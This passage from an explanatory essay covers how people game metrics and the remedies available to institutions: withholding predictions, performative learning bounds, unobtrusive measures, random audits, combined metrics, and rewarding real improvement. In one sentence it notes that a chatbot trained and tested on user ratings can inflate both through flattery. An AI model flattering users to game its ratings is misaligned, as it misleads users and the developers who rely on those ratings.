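Some students must go without a forecast that might have helped them. This is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the forecasts help, or when the district can't afford to help everyone. Withholding predictions also works badly when people respond before they receive one. An applicant who closes a credit card because a bank has published its formula will do so whether or not the bank later withholds the score. To measure that response, the bank would have to use different formulas in different towns and compare the towns.

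### Learning from people the model has changed

Even a large pilot can mislead an institution, because the model changes the people in it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on the extra error when a model trained on such people makes predictions for everyone else. The limits get looser as a larger share of the sample responds to the model. An employment office that uses forecasts to help more jobseekers therefore has weaker guarantees about how its retrained model will perform elsewhere.

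These limits come from a worst case in which people in the pilot make the predictions come true while people elsewhere do the opposite. For example, if a navigation app were piloted in San Francisco, drivers there might do what it predicted while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area did the reverse. The app's maker would see excellent results until it released the app to everyone.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3 per cent). Treating these changes as responses to a model, the researchers calculated with 95 per cent confidence that a retrained model's error would be at most 0.3 higher on the wider population than on the sample. The response accounts for 0.29 of this and sampling error for 0.01. Always predicting 50 per cent gives an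 error of 0.69 on the same scale, so the guarantee is weak even though so few people changed. The actual extra error could be far smaller. The calculation is only an illustration, because applying the theory properly requires records of past predictions, which institutions seldom have.

The theory's strongest guarantee is for the first model, trained before anybody responded. Later rounds are still useful because they show how many people respond, and a better estimate of that number strengthens the first model's guarantee. However, the model with the strongest guarantee may not have the lowest error; in the example of the coin that responds to its forecast, retraining reduced the error from 0.190 to 0.179. An institution could retrain but keep the first model for comparison, and withhold predictions from a small random group so that it always has some data the model hasn't affected.

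### Measures that nobody has a reason to game

Another approach is to use nonreactive measures, as Campbell recommended. *Unobtrusive Measures* (Eugene Webb, Campbell and two colleagues, 1966) collects many of them. In its best-known example, a Chicago museum had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks far more often than tiles elsewhere. The worn tiles showed which exhibit was popular, and no visitor had walked differently to influence the result.

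Measures such as the wear on a museum's floor tiles are often crude. Tiles also wear out near an entrance, whatever is on display there. Like crime records, these measures are safe from manipulation only while nothing depends on them. If the museum paid its curators according to the wear on their floors, a curator could move the exhibits to lengthen the queue and increase the wear.

A low-stakes test given to a small sample, like the national assessment in the United States, offers similar protection against gaming. Apart from noise and a possible lack of effort by students, its main limitation is that officials can't use it to reward a school without giving that school a reason to game it.

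Random audits can protect a metric that carries rewards. Suppose a teacher would gain £1,000 by altering answer sheets, the district retests one class in 20, and a retest detects four out of five cases. The chance of being caught is 4 per cent, so the penalty has to be worth more than £25,000 for the expected loss to exceed the gain. Losing a job might be enough, but a formal warning would not. Auditors also need something definite to detect. A retest with fresh questions can expose forged answers, but it gives less clear evidence against a teacher who broke no rule and spent the year drilling the usual topics.

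A decision-maker can also spread the reward over several measures. Suppose a decision uses one metric with a κ of 8, which gives a self-consistent R-squared of 0.42. The decision-maker then replaces it with the average of two equally good metrics that people have to game separately. Each counts for half as much, so people game each one half as much. If the same people are good at gaming both, κ falls to 2 and R-squared rises to 0.59. If skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the other, averaging also cancels some of the differences in gaming between people, so κ falls to 1 and R-squared rises to 0.68.

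The benefit of using two metrics disappears if one trick raises both. For example, flattery can do this when a developer both trains and tests a chatbot on users' ratings. Using many metrics doesn't guarantee protection either, since law schools found ways to game several parts of their ranking at once.

### Making improvement the easiest way up

Even an accurate metric can damage the work it leaves out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays more for a task that is easy to measure, the worker gives up more pay by spending time on the others, and so neglects them.

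Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between drilling arithmetic and discussing harder problems. Pupils need both, and their progress is the product of the hours spent on each. A teacher on a fixed salary might spend five hours on each, which gives 25. A bonus for arithmetic scores might change the split to nine hours and one, which gives 9, so pupils make less progress even though their arithmetic scores are genuine. If the employer can't measure the neglected task, a weaker bonus or none at all may be best. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest.

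The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked when a scoring rule can lead people to put their effort into real improvement. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), they consider someone with a fixed amount of effort who can divide it among several activities. The evaluator sees only the resulting scores. Suppose that a student's hour of work earns the following points:

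| Activity | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 3 |
| Memorising likely test answers | 4 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 4 |

If only the test counts, the student will memorise answers. If the test and homework count equally, studying is the best choice because it earns six points an hour and the alternatives earn four.

Changing the weights doesn't always work. If an hour of memorising earned 7 points on the test and an hour of copying earned 7 on homework, half an hour of each would earn 3.5 points on both. That beats studying on both measures, so no choice of weights could make studying the best use of time. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, a rule that rewards higher scores can induce an activity only if no other mix of activities gives scores at least as high for less effort. When that condition holds, a weighted sum of the scores is enough.

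Otherwise the school has to change the measures themselves. If pupils did their homework under supervision, copying might earn only 2 points. Memorising would still earn 7 on the test, so the school could also count homework twice. An hour of studying would then earn 9 points, memorising 7 and copying 4.

To use this method, the evaluator has to know how much each activity is rewarded and whether it improves the underlying quality. Podimata describes research that separates features that cause the outcome from those that are only correlated with it. Studying more makes a student a better candidate for university, but moving to a weaker school to get a higher class rank does not. Data from before the rule was introduced may show that both study time and class rank predict success, but not which would still predict it once students tried to change it. Finding that out requires an experiment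 or good knowledge of the subject. Brazil's university entrance exam suggests that a broad test can reward useful preparation.

This remedy can conflict with giving the metric less weight. A lower weight discourages useless coaching, but it also discourages studying. Frankel and Kartik find that a decision-maker who values a higher metric for its own sake should give it more weight than accuracy alone would justify. The same can be true of a university that values the ability to prepare. In their model, the best weight is above the self-consistent one if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the university wants to predict, when the ease of shifting the metric, *m*, is 1 and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated.

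### What each remedy requires

The table lists what a decision-maker has to know about people's response before using each remedy.

| Remedy | What the decision-maker must know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the metric less weight | How much gaming varies between people | Rivals or routine refitting push the weight back up |
| Publish only a score | How much gaming varies on each feature | The user of the score can get the underlying data |
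| Make the rule steeper and subtract the gaming | That everybody will make the same change | Some people refuse to game or can't |
| Fit the model to the expected response | What it costs people to change each feature | Costs change, or people misunderstand the rule |
| Withhold predictions at random | Very little in advance | People respond before they receive a prediction |
| Use unobtrusive or low-stakes measures | That nobody gains by changing them | Somebody attaches a reward to them |
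| Audit at random | What gaming earns and how often an audit detects it | The gaming breaks no rule |
| Combine several measures | Whether one trick raises them all | The measures share a weakness |
| Reward real improvement | The cheapest way to raise each measure | Gaming is cheaper on every measure |

Randomisation and low-stakes measures require the least knowledge, and they can supply the knowledge that the other remedies need. Suppose a university treats each extra point on an entrance test as 0.8 points of ability, and gives a random sample of applicants a second test that doesn't count. After allowing for luck on both tests, it finds that the entrance test accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in ability. If gaming is unrelated to ability, κ is (1/0.6 − 1)/0.8², or about 1.04, and the best weight is about 0.58. The university would have to repeat the second test periodically,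 because a new coaching industry could change κ without changing the average score much.
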